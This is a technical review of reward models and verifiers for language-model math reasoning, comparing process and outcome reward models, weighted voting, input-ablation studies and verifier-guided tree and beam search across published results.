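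Their detailed results are less clear-cut. Three publicly released models trained on continuation labels averaged higher with the product of the step scores (64.2%, 64.2% and 64.9%) than with the last score (64.1%, 63.9% and 63.1%). Using the last score also removes most of the reason for having step scores, since an estimate of success made after the final answer is in effect an outcome score.

### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

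Uesato and colleagues, whose outcome reward model beat voting on GSM8K by 7.5 points, also trained a process reward model. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. With 96 samples per problem, the process model's weighted vote was right 85.9% of the time and the outcome model's 85.2%, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319. Because the process model started from the outcome model's weights, this result shows that a small number of step labels added almost nothing to the final-answer accuracy of a trained outcome model.

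The team also had people check the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. Of those returned by majority voting, 11.4% contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% for the outcome model and 3.5% for the process model. The annotators often disagreed, and the ranges for the two reward models overlap almost completely. The drop from 11.4% to 4.4% is still striking, because the outcome model never saw a step label. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

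Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more step labels. Their generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 held-out MATH problems.

| Selection among 1,860 solutions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

The process model led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose. A stronger base model does not explain this lead, because the generator and both reward models came from the same GPT-4 base model. The vote got no extra samples to make up for the reward model's computation, but more would probably have changed little, since 1,860 samples already identify the most common answer quite precisely.

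The comparison between the two reward models is weaker because their training data differed. The outcome model was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times the size of PRM800K with no solutions in common. PRM800K consisted mostly of hand-picked wrong solutions. The team also ran a controlled comparison using small models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They labeled the same solutions in three ways: step labels from the large process model, a single label per solution from that same model, and a single label from checking the final answer.

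Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size when the reward models chose among 500 solutions. Whole-solution labels from the large model were clearly better than final-answer checks, presumably because the large model rejected solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. So part of the advantage of step labels over an ordinary outcome model comes from more accurate labels, and the rest comes from showing where the mistake is. However, the step labels also passed more of the large model's knowledge to the small one.

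The result held up on newer questions. On 234 questions from recent Advanced Placement and American Mathematics Competitions exams, with 100 samples per question, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The process model scored highest on all four kinds of exam. The outcome model scored below voting on three of them, with an 11-point gap in calculus, and beat it overall only because it did much better on the competition questions.

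Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their findings and those of 2022 to the amount of labeling. Their curves suggest that a little process supervision gives results similar to a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better only with more labels.

*Math-Shepherd* seemed to remove the need for human labels. Its process reward model scored 44.5% on MATH-500 when choosing among 256 solutions from a LLaMA2-70B generator, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for majority voting. It also did better than a model trained on the human-labeled PRM800K dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to having four times as much data, and partly to the fact that PRM800K's labeled solutions came from GPT-4, while the test solutions came from a LLaMA model.

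The same paper contains an early warning. The team used its reward model to train a smaller generator, Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning, and then compared selection methods before and after:

| Selection among 256 solutions, MATH-500 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| Process reward model | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Vote weighted by process score | 38.3% | 43.5% |

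Once the generator improved, both reward models did worse than majority voting. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was too weak for the stronger generator. Alternatively, training may have already removed the mistakes the reward model could detect. They also found that a small reward model paired with a large generator did worse than voting. In the 2021 experiments, small verifiers still helped large generators, but the baseline was a single answer rather than a vote.

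### Newer generators and stronger votes

By 2025, process reward models normally did worse than majority voting. Zhang and colleagues tested seven publicly released ones on eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Choosing answers with these models gave average accuracies between 61.6% and 64.9%, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. Three of the team's own early models also scored below voting. Only the reward models it trained after filtering the labels did better, by a margin that depended on which model generated the answers.

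| Selection among eight answers | 7B generator | 72B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen process reward model, 7B | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen process reward model, 72B | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen outcome reward model, 72B | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| Coverage | 74.7% | 77.5% |

With the small generator, the 72B process model beats voting by 3.1 points, which is 36% of the gap between the vote and coverage. With a 72B generator, the lead is 0.5 points, or 7% of the gap. The 7B process model goes from 1.4 points ahead of the vote to 0.3 behind. The gap is about the same size with both generators, so a lack of correct candidates does not explain the drop. The larger reward model was trained from a 72B model that can solve these problems well itself, and much of its lead over the small generator's vote may come from that ability. The experiment does not include that model's own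 answers, which would show whether this is the case.

The table also gives little evidence that step labels themselves help. The 72B outcome model is within half a point of the 72B process model in both columns, even though it is much worse at locating mistakes, scoring 38.9 on ProcessBench to the process model's 78.3. With 64 samples on a partly different set of benchmarks, the outcome model was ahead, 60.5% to 59.2%. That lead comes from one competition with 30 problems, where the outcome model got 11 right and the process model got 7. On the average of the other five benchmarks, the process model was ahead by a point.

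Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that best-of-N is a poor test of a process reward model. On ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer but a faulty step, every earlier public model located the fault less than 30% of the time, while their own models did so 54% and 58% of the time. Four of the public models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were largely scoring the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who tune process reward models for best-of-N effectively end up with outcome reward models.

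This is a good argument for anyone who needs sound reasoning, such as a teacher or someone checking a proof. It is not relevant to users who only want the right answer, because the models' insensitivity to faulty steps does not matter to them and majority voting still did better.

Outside mathematics, the case for step scores is even weaker. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, which compared four kinds of reward model across 14 domains, found discriminative outcome and process models about equally good. Generative process models were not competitive, and generative outcome models were the most reliable, with gains in every domain. The paper attributes these results to noisy step labels, which came from another language model, and to the length of modern solutions. If a reward model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it passes a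 flawless ten-step solution 60% of the time but a flawless 40-step solution only 13% of the time. Long solutions also contain mistakes that the generator later corrects, and a product or minimum of step scores still penalizes the solution for them.

None of this directly contradicts the 2023 result. Lightman and colleagues used human labels on their own generator's solutions and a reward model as large as the generator. Most later systems have lacked one or both.

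### Weighing votes by their scores

Best-of-N selection ignores how many samples reach the same answer, and majority voting ignores the samples' scores. Uesato and colleagues combined the two methods by adding up the scores behind each answer. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later worked out how each vote should be weighted.

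Suppose a generator writes several solutions to a problem, with m different final answers among them. Solution i has the reward-model score pᵢ. The derivation makes these assumptions:

- before looking at the solutions, every answer is equally likely to be right;
- the solutions are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed, and each score depends only on its own solution and whether that solution is correct;
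- the generator gives the right answer with probability q, and each particular wrong answer with probability (1 − q)/(m − 1).

Now take the hypothesis that answer a is the right one. Each solution ending in a adds log P(pᵢ | correct) + log q to the log-likelihood of the evidence. Every other solution adds log P(pᵢ | wrong) + log[(1 − q)/(m − 1)]. Subtract from this the total that would result if all the solutions were wrong, which is the same whichever answer is under consideration. The solutions that do not end in a cancel out, and each one that does is left with the weight

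wᵢ = log [P(pᵢ | correct) / P(pᵢ | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

The best choice is the answer with the largest total weight. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and every solution has the same weight. The rule then becomes a majority vote, as long as the generator is right more often than a random pick among the m answers.

Under the derived rule, a weight is negative when a score is much more typical of wrong solutions than of right ones. If q is one half and m is 5, the second term is log 4, or about 1.4. A solution whose score is ten times as common among wrong solutions then gets −2.3 + 1.4 = −0.9. Three such solutions that agree on an answer lower its total to −2.7, so it loses to an answer backed by a single solution with an uninformative score, which gets 1.4. In a plain weighted vote, three solutions scored 0.2 would beat one scored 0.5, because every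 additional solution adds support even when its score is low.

The formula's weak point is that it treats each repeated answer as independent evidence. Generators repeat particular mistakes, as when the generator in the chicken-feed problem kept answering 2. A reward model that gives such a mistake a high score once will probably do so each time.

Nobody knows q or the two score distributions for a new problem. Kuang and colleagues tried estimating them, but did better with simple weight functions with one adjustable number, b. The linear version sets the weight to p − b, and the logit version sets it to logit(p) − logit(b), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. In both, a solution that scores below b counts against its answer. They chose b separately for each pairing of generator and reward model, using a labeled calibration set of 1,000 problems for MATH or 100 for MATH-500.

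They tested five generators with seven reward models, 35 pairs in all, and gave every method the same solutions and scores. For five of the reward models they report accuracy with 32 samples, averaged here over the generators:

| Reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Plain weighted vote | Linear, p − b | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 55.8% | 51.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
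| Qwen-PRM-7B | 55.8% | 60.8% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 62.1% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 55.8% | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 55.8% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 57.5% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% |

Majority voting does not use the reward model, so its score should be the same in every row. It is 1.7 points higher in the last row, which suggests that this row used different solutions or problems and is not comparable to the others.

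Best-of-N does better here than in the Qwen team's tests. Majority voting beats best-of-N on average with only one reward model, the one trained on PRM800K, and in 7 of the 25 individual pairs. The generators here are mostly weaker than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which probably explains some of the difference.

The linear column serves as an ablation because the linear method with b set to zero is exactly the plain weighted vote. The gap between those two columns therefore measures the gain from subtracting a constant and allowing negative weights. The gain is 0.2 points with the PRM800K model and between 1.6 and 2.6 points with the others, which is large for a change that needs no new model or extra samples. The best value of b was above zero for every generator.

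In the paper's headline result, the logit method passes the accuracy of the plain weighted vote with 21.3% of the computation, averaged over all 35 pairs on MATH-500. On the larger MATH set, the figure is 37.1%. Both methods use a reward model, so these figures compare ways of using its scores and do not show whether a reward model improves accuracy more than using the same computation to sample more votes. Weights fitted to each problem using the answer key scored about three to five points higher than the calibrated methods, but the team's attempts to predict such weights for new problems failed.

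### Problems where most samples are wrong

When most samples for a problem are correct, majority voting also picks the correct answer, so a trained selector can only match it or do worse. The selector can beat voting only on problems where correct solutions are in the minority, and average accuracy hides how well it does on them.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Eric Korman, 2026) reports results for these problems separately. Its selector is a language model trained to write out the reasoning when given both the question and the answer. It scores a candidate by computing, in a single pass, the average log-probability of the candidate's reasoning given its answer. The score is high if the reasoning and answer fit together the way they do in correct solutions. When trained on correct solutions alone, the model learned to ignore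 the answer, so Korman added a penalty whenever correct solutions to a problem did not score higher than incorrect ones by a set margin.

The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that had already been through reinforcement learning on the task, and the selector was a copy of it with its own small add-on weights. It therefore had separate training but the same origin. With 32 samples per problem, and counting only problems with both right and wrong samples, the results were:

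| Problems | Number | Random pick | Majority vote | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 56.1% | 75.3% | 96.9% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
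| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

(Voting can still succeed when correct samples are in the minority, because wrong samples may be scattered over many answers. This happens often in Countdown.)

On Countdown, selection error fell from 24.7% to 3.1%, and almost all of that drop came from the about 750 minority problems. A selector that only agreed with the consensus could not have produced this result. A stronger base model does not explain it either, because the selector is a copy of the generator.

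Countdown is an unusually favorable task, however. The answer is an arithmetic expression that must use four given numbers and reach a target, so it contains most of the solution. A few lines of code could check it without error. Simply picking the sample with the shortest reasoning was right 86.9% of the time, achieving more than half of the selector's gain over voting. Korman did not compare the method with an ordinary outcome or process reward model, so the benefit of scoring backwards is unknown.

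A GSM8K answer is a single number and reveals much less. There the selector solved about 27 more minority problems than the vote, doubling its accuracy on them, but lost about 23 majority problems by overruling a correct consensus. The overall lead of 1.1 points is within the noise. The selector had learned something useful beyond the vote but also applied it where the vote was already right, which the average alone doesn't show.

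A deployed system cannot sort problems this way because that requires the answer key. The size of the majority gives some indication, and a weighted vote takes it into account by letting a large majority outweigh a moderate difference in scores. The paper does not report a weighted vote with its selector, so it is unclear how many of those 23 problems a weighted vote would have answered correctly.

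## What reward models read when the question or the evidence is removed

A reward model could beat random choice by comparing each solution with the question or just by detecting arithmetic errors, so its accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which method it uses. Input ablations can help distinguish the two. Researchers keep the scoring model and the candidates fixed, delete or change part of the model's input, and record whether its scores and choices change. This can also show whether the model relies on things that should not matter, such as the order of the candidates or a software agent's commentary on its own patch.

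The mathematics tests in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) support a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. It concludes, roughly, that reward models never check a solution against the problem, because their scores barely change when the problem statement is removed.

### Six edits to the input

The Salesforce team tested four reward models trained to predict correctness. Two were Skywork process models built on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one an outcome model and the other a process model. For the process models, the team used only the score after the last step, which is in effect an outcome score. The solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math models and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and three harder sets: OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En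 and Minerva Math.

The researchers edited the input in six ways:

- delete the question;
- swap in the question from another problem;
- replace the numbers in the question with random ones;
- delete the first half of the solution's steps;
- delete the last half;
- delete every step and leave only the final answer.

The paper reports raw score changes for one pairing, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and the small Skywork model, with 32 solutions per question. Each change is the absolute difference between a solution's scores before and after the edit. The paper plots these differences without giving averages, so only their order is clear. Deleting the question generally changed scores least. Deleting the last half of the steps often changed them more than deleting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Among the edits to the question, swapping it had a moderate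 effect and changing its numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K.

A change in raw scores need not change which solution wins. If every candidate for a problem loses 0.4, the same one still comes first. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured best-of-N accuracy for four of the edits. The table averages four benchmarks, leaving out GaoKao. (It uses averages recomputed from the benchmark scores, because two of those printed for the 7B model do not match them.)

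| What the reward model read | Llama outcome model, N = 8 | Llama process model, N = 8 | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, single answer | 24.8% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% | 31.1% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| First half of the steps deleted | 32.2% | 30.8% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
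| Last half of the steps deleted | 32.6% | 29.7% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Full solution, another problem's question | 24.0% | 23.2% | 65.4% | 64.5% |

Deleting the question removed roughly a quarter of the reward models' gain. The two Skywork models lost an average of 0.5 points from an average gain of 2.1 across pools of 4, 8 and 16 candidates. With eight candidates, the Llama outcome model lost about 3 points of a 10-point gain, and the Llama process model lost about 2 of 8. For the Llama outcome model, deleting the question reduced the gain about as much as deleting either half of the solution. Xu and colleagues call the effect of deleting the question minor, citing the 0.4 points that the small Skywork model lost, but that model had gained only 2.1 points with the question included.

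The Skywork results are too noisy to interpret individually. With 16 candidates, deleting the question lowered the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.0 points and raised it on Minerva Math by 2.6.

The swapped question is the most informative edit. When the question was swapped, both Llama models lost their whole gain and did slightly worse than a single answer. A model that ignored the question would have made the same choices as before, so both models plainly used the question when it was there, even though they could do fairly well without it.

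The experiment doesn't include a comparison with majority voting, which also selects an answer without reading the question. In the Qwen team's tests on the same 7B generator, most process reward models scored lower than majority voting. Majority voting might therefore produce the Skywork gains of two or three points without any reward model.

### Why even a perfect score might not change

Xu and colleagues define the ideal score r*(x, y) as the probability that solution y is correct given question x. When the question is missing, the best possible score is an average over the questions that the solution might be answering:

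score without the question = Σ P(x | y) r*(x, y), summed over possible questions x

If the solution makes its question obvious, P(x | y) is close to 1 for the true question and the average is almost the same as r*(x, y). Even an ideal verifier's score would then hardly change when the question is removed. Solutions to word problems often make the question obvious. For example, one that begins "16 people share 4 × 24 = 96 cookies equally" restates most of the problem. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, rely on the same property. They train a decoder to recover a representation of the prompt's intent from the answer alone, and use the decoder's errors to tie a reward model more closely to the prompt.

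The candidates also limit what deleting the question can show. They were generated with the question as input, so most of them address the right problem. A model that checked for this would usually find nothing wrong, so removing the check has little effect on scores. The check matters for coherent solutions to a different problem, like the one that took the feed already given and divided it by the number of chickens. Other mistakes are visible without the question. A solution that contains 4 × 24 = 86 is wrong whatever the problem was, and a model that caught only such errors could still rank candidates quite well.

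The effect of changing the numbers in a question also looks more like checking the solution than the paper's title suggests. A solution that was correct is almost certainly wrong after the change, so a good verifier should lower its score sharply. The effect should be largest where most solutions start out correct, which probably explains why it was strongest on GSM8K.

Swapping the question for a different one changed the score less than changing the question's numbers did. This is harder to reconcile with careful checking, because a solution to a different problem is at least as wrong as one with outdated numbers. The model may judge the solution alone when the question looks irrelevant, or it may do something much simpler than checking, such as matching the question's numbers to those in the solution. Changing "twice as many" to "half as many" in the question would help separate these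 possibilities, because it changes the right answer while keeping the same numerals. The study did not test an edit of that kind. It also tested new numbers only on raw scores, so their effect on best-of-N is unknown.

The deletion results show that these models can achieve most of their gain without the question, but the models may still use the question when it is present and may be able to verify a solution against it.

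### Solutions that are coherent but wrong

The more serious worry is that a reward model might accept any coherent solution. Testing this requires solutions that are coherent but wrong, which deletion does not produce. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that both discriminative and generative process reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to training data, in which even failed solutions usually contain many correct steps before the first serious error. In *Reward Under Attack*, Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami (2026) found that changes of style moved scores by less than 0.1, but that models detected corrupted logic inconsistently and missed different corruptions. *EST-PRM* (2026) reports that a model that performs well on ordinary solutions may still give unstable scores when the reasoning is restructured without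 changing its correctness.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built training data to teach this distinction. They took a verified chain of symbolic reasoning, inserted an error at one step, and recomputed the later steps as though that step were true. A program confirmed that the altered step did not follow from the earlier ones. The rest of the solution stayed coherent, so a model couldn't find the error by looking for a general breakdown in the reasoning. Training on these pairs improved best-of-8 selection on logic benchmarks, with preliminary signs of transfer to mathematics. This suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from the training data.

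### Wrong prompts and preference models

Two studies tried similar substitutions on reward models for general conversation, and their findings seem at first to conflict. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took answer pairs from one reward model's training data and replaced each pair's prompt with others from the dataset. The difference between the two answers' scores stayed centered on its original value. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the usual training method, which rewards the model for scoring the preferred answer above the rejected one. Since each pair of answers typically appears with only one prompt, a model can learn to widen the gap between their scores without using the prompt.

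In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that the prompt strongly affects reward model scores. They scored each answer with its own prompt and with four random wrong ones. Across seven reward models, 88% to 99% of answers scored highest with their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. The wrong prompts lowered scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average.

Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose two answers score 3 and 1 under their own prompt, and 0 and −2 under a wrong one. The wrong prompt lowers both scores, but the gap is still 2, so best-of-N would pick the same answer. More generally, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that if every score shifts by an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt, all choices within that prompt stay the same. The shift can still change which answers pass a fixed threshold, so a model could be reliable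 for ranking answers but not for accepting or rejecting them. Xu and colleagues tested mathematics models trained on labels of "correct" or "incorrect", which constrain the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them.

*Poolwise* found that the choice of wrong prompt moved a score about as much as the choice of answer did. This could partly explain the swapped-question result. If Xu and colleagues gave different wrong questions to candidates for the same problem, those questions would have added noise to the ranking and contributed to the Llama models' collapse. They do not report whether all the candidates shared one wrong question.

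Unfamiliar formatting can have a similar effect. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the end-of-text marker, which carries no information about the answer, the penalty for a wrong prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use one. They also caution that replacing every prompt with a generic instruction may give the model a kind of input it has rarely seen. An empty question carries the same risk. Both studies use preference models on general prompts, so neither replicates the mathematics experiment.

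### Facts extracted from an image

In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied problems where part of the evidence is a picture. A model that misreads a diagram can reason correctly from the wrong measurement, and a process reward model that also misreads the diagram will score the steps highly. In their system, the generator states the visual fact behind each step, and a separate model extracts a structured list of facts from the image, such as the height of a cylinder or which two lines are perpendicular. The system compares the stated facts with this list to calculate how reliable the solution's visual claims are. If reliability is low, it shrinks the scores of steps that depend on the image.

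The team removed or altered the evidence and measured macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with a correctness label for each step. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for incorrect steps, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Evidence available to the verifier | Macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Image and structured facts | 67.46 | – |
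| Image, with a caption in place of the facts | 63.38 | −4.08 |
| Image, with an empty list of facts | 62.11 | −5.35 |
| Image, with a noisy caption | 61.18 | −6.28 |
| Image, with the facts shuffled | 59.82 | −7.64 |
| Structured facts, no image | 54.93 | −12.53 |
| Neither image nor facts | 48.23 | −19.23 |

The first two losses don't show whether the content of the extra text matters. Any text might help by giving the model more tokens to process or by prompting it to pay attention to the diagram. The shuffled list tests this by keeping the facts but scrambling their relations, so the verifier gets a similar amount of text in the same format. If any such text helped, the verifier should have done better with the shuffled list than with the empty one, but it did 2.29 points worse. It must have used the listed relations between parts of the figure, and false relations misled it. Wrong evidence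 did more damage than missing evidence, as with the Llama models and the swapped questions.

Wang and colleagues also corrupted a growing share of the fields in the fact list. Performance fell steadily for every judge they tried, though only mildly at low levels of corruption. This is good evidence that accurate facts help the verifier, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Leaving out the fact list while keeping the image lowered performance by only 3.32 points, compared with 5.35 for an empty list, possibly because an empty list suggests that the picture contains nothing relevant.

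The ablation gives much less support to the proposed mechanism. The system multiplies a step's score by a factor between 0 and 1, and counts the step as correct if the result is above zero. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a score's sign, so the adjustment cannot alter any verdict used to compute F1. The gain must come from somewhere else, most likely from including the facts in the verifier's input. The extractor that supplies those facts was trained on the output of a 235-billion-parameter model that had seen reference solutions, while the verifier has only 7 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's better vision.

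Dropping facts from the list reduced macro-F1 to 35.77, far below the score with no image and no facts. The team's explanation, incomplete evidence, doesn't account for this drop, because an empty list is even less complete and lowered the score by only 5.35 points. The corrupted input may have broken the verifier. For comparison, a judge that gave every step the same verdict would get a macro-F1 of p/(1 + p), where p is the share of steps for which that verdict is right, or 40% if p is two thirds.

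All these ablations measure verdicts on individual steps. The full system also improved best-of-8 accuracy, from 32.8% to 41.7% with the smallest generator, but the team did not repeat that test with the facts removed or shuffled, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on the facts.

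## Search guided by a trained scorer

In best-of-N, a reward model scores only finished solutions, so coverage depends only on the generator. In guided search, scores determine which unfinished solutions the generator continues, so coverage also depends on the scorer. This can lead to correct solutions that independent sampling would have missed, but a poor scorer can also eliminate some that sampling would have found.

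### How a score steers generation

Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, called the beam, and extends them together. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a simple version with b paths in the beam and K candidates at each step:

1. The generator writes K versions of the first step.
2. The scorer gives each candidate a score, and the system keeps the b highest.
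3. The generator writes K/b different next steps for each path in the beam, which makes K candidates again.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until every path in the beam has reached an answer.

With K = 64 and b = 8, the system keeps 8 candidates at every step and discards the other 56. With b = 1, the method becomes greedy search, which develops a single solution by always taking the highest-scoring next step.

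Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree with the question at its root and possible next steps as its branches. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe four phases, which the system repeats until it has used up its computing budget:

1. Selection: starting at the question, the system follows branches to the edge of the tree. It favors branches with high average scores but sometimes tries ones it has rarely visited.
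2. Expansion: the generator writes several possible next steps from that point.
3. Rollout: the generator continues from a new step until it reaches an answer.
4. Backpropagation: the scorer scores the finished solution, and the system updates the average score of every step that led to it.

Beam search never returns to a path it has dropped, while Monte Carlo tree search can. But if the scorer gives a wrong branch a high score, Monte Carlo tree search then visits that branch more often and the right one less.

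Guiding a search requires more accurate scores than ranking finished answers. When ranking, a reward model can misjudge most of the correct solutions in a pool and still succeed if one of them ranks first. Beam search fails if every viable path drops out of the beam at any step, because later scores can't restore them. If a scorer keeps at least one viable path 98% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, a viable path remains after 20 steps on only 67% of problems. The scorer also has less information early in a solution, when it must predict what the generator will write next as well as judge the text so far.

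### How accurate the scorer has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured this by directly varying the scorer's accuracy. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for questions from the Spider and Bird datasets and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. These models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, but few later studies isolate the scorer's accuracy as cleanly.

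The team compared three ways of using a scorer, which they call a discriminator. Re-ranking is best-of-N with five samples. In iterative correction, the generator revises its best program for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve for three rounds. Tree search takes the highest-scoring partial program, has the generator add one line or clause in several ways, and completes each version. Each addition receives the highest score among its completions.

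To simulate a discriminator of adjustable accuracy, the team computed a true score s by comparing a program's output with the correct output. The simulated discriminator returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. If every program's true score is either 1 or 0 and ties count as half, τ is also the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect program, that the discriminator ranks correctly. It scores the correct program higher with probability τ² and scores the two equally with probability 2τ(1 − τ), so the share is τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ.

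Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when τ was 0.8 or lower, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to overtake them. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until τ reached 1. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods in these simulations, mainly because the generator had to complete many partial programs.

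The 90% threshold depends on how the simulation produces errors, which is by flipping scores at random. A trained discriminator tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs, so a search that scores many variants of one wrong program would not average the error away. The required accuracy could therefore be higher than 90%.

Tree search was not always the best method, even with a perfect discriminator. On Bird, re-ranking reached 27.0%, tree search 29.3% and iterative correction 32.7%, although the difference between the last two could be chance. Chen's team examined the 25 questions that only iterative correction solved. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. This can happen early in the search, when no completion has succeeded yet and every candidate scores zero.

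The team then tested real discriminators. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B to tell correct programs from wrong ones that the generator had written. This raised the share of Spider pairs it ranked correctly from 58.2% to 69.7%. Separately, they let discriminators see whether each program ran and what it returned. The table gives accuracy on 400 Spider questions, where the generator's single most likely answer was right 62.3% of the time.

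| Discriminator | Pairs ranked correctly | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| Prompted, with program output | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with program output | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Perfect (simulated) | – | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Without program output, fine-tuning added 4.0 points to re-ranking but only 0.5 points (two questions) to tree search, and neither method reached the accuracy of the single answer. With program output, fine-tuning added about 5 points to both. This fits the simulation, in which tree search began to benefit only when the discriminator was already quite accurate. Running the programs improved the discriminator by 25.4 points, compared with 11.5 from fine-tuning.

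The last two rows show the effects of selection and guidance separately. Re-ranking with the best real discriminator came within a point of re-ranking with a perfect one, so better selection among the five samples could add at most a point. When a perfect discriminator guided the search, accuracy reached 76%, 5 points higher than with re-ranking, because guidance changed which programs the generator wrote. None of the real discriminators achieved any of that gain.

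With the best real discriminator, tree search missed 28 Spider questions that re-ranking got right. The discriminator scored a wrong query above a right one in 17 of them, and the search stopped before finding a correct query in the other 11. Iterative correction missed 37 questions that re-ranking got right. In 15 of those, it had written the correct query, then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

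GPT-4-Turbo ranked 93.8% of the GSM8K pairs correctly, above the simulated threshold, but Chen and colleagues did not use it in a search because of its cost. Their conclusion that language models were not accurate enough to guide tree search therefore applies to the cheaper models they ran.

### More paths, and what the scorer discards

A scorer that helps a search along one path may harm a search along many. Yu and colleagues compared the coverage of beam search and repeated sampling, in which the generator writes independent solutions, with both methods producing the same number of finished solutions. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators, each with two scorers, a value model trained on final answers and a process reward model trained on the step labels from *Math-Shepherd*.

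With a single path, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the process reward model raised coverage by more than 20 points over one unguided sample. By 16 paths, repeated sampling had passed guided search, and at 32 it led by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value model's search at four paths and led by about 20 points at 32.

The next table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage with guided search minus its coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points, by MATH problem difficulty.

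| Difficulty | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | Process model, 1 path | Process model, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

With 32 paths, guided search lost far more on hard problems than on easy ones, even though it should be most useful on hard problems, where independent samples rarely succeed. When the researchers left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the value model's deficit on those problems grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

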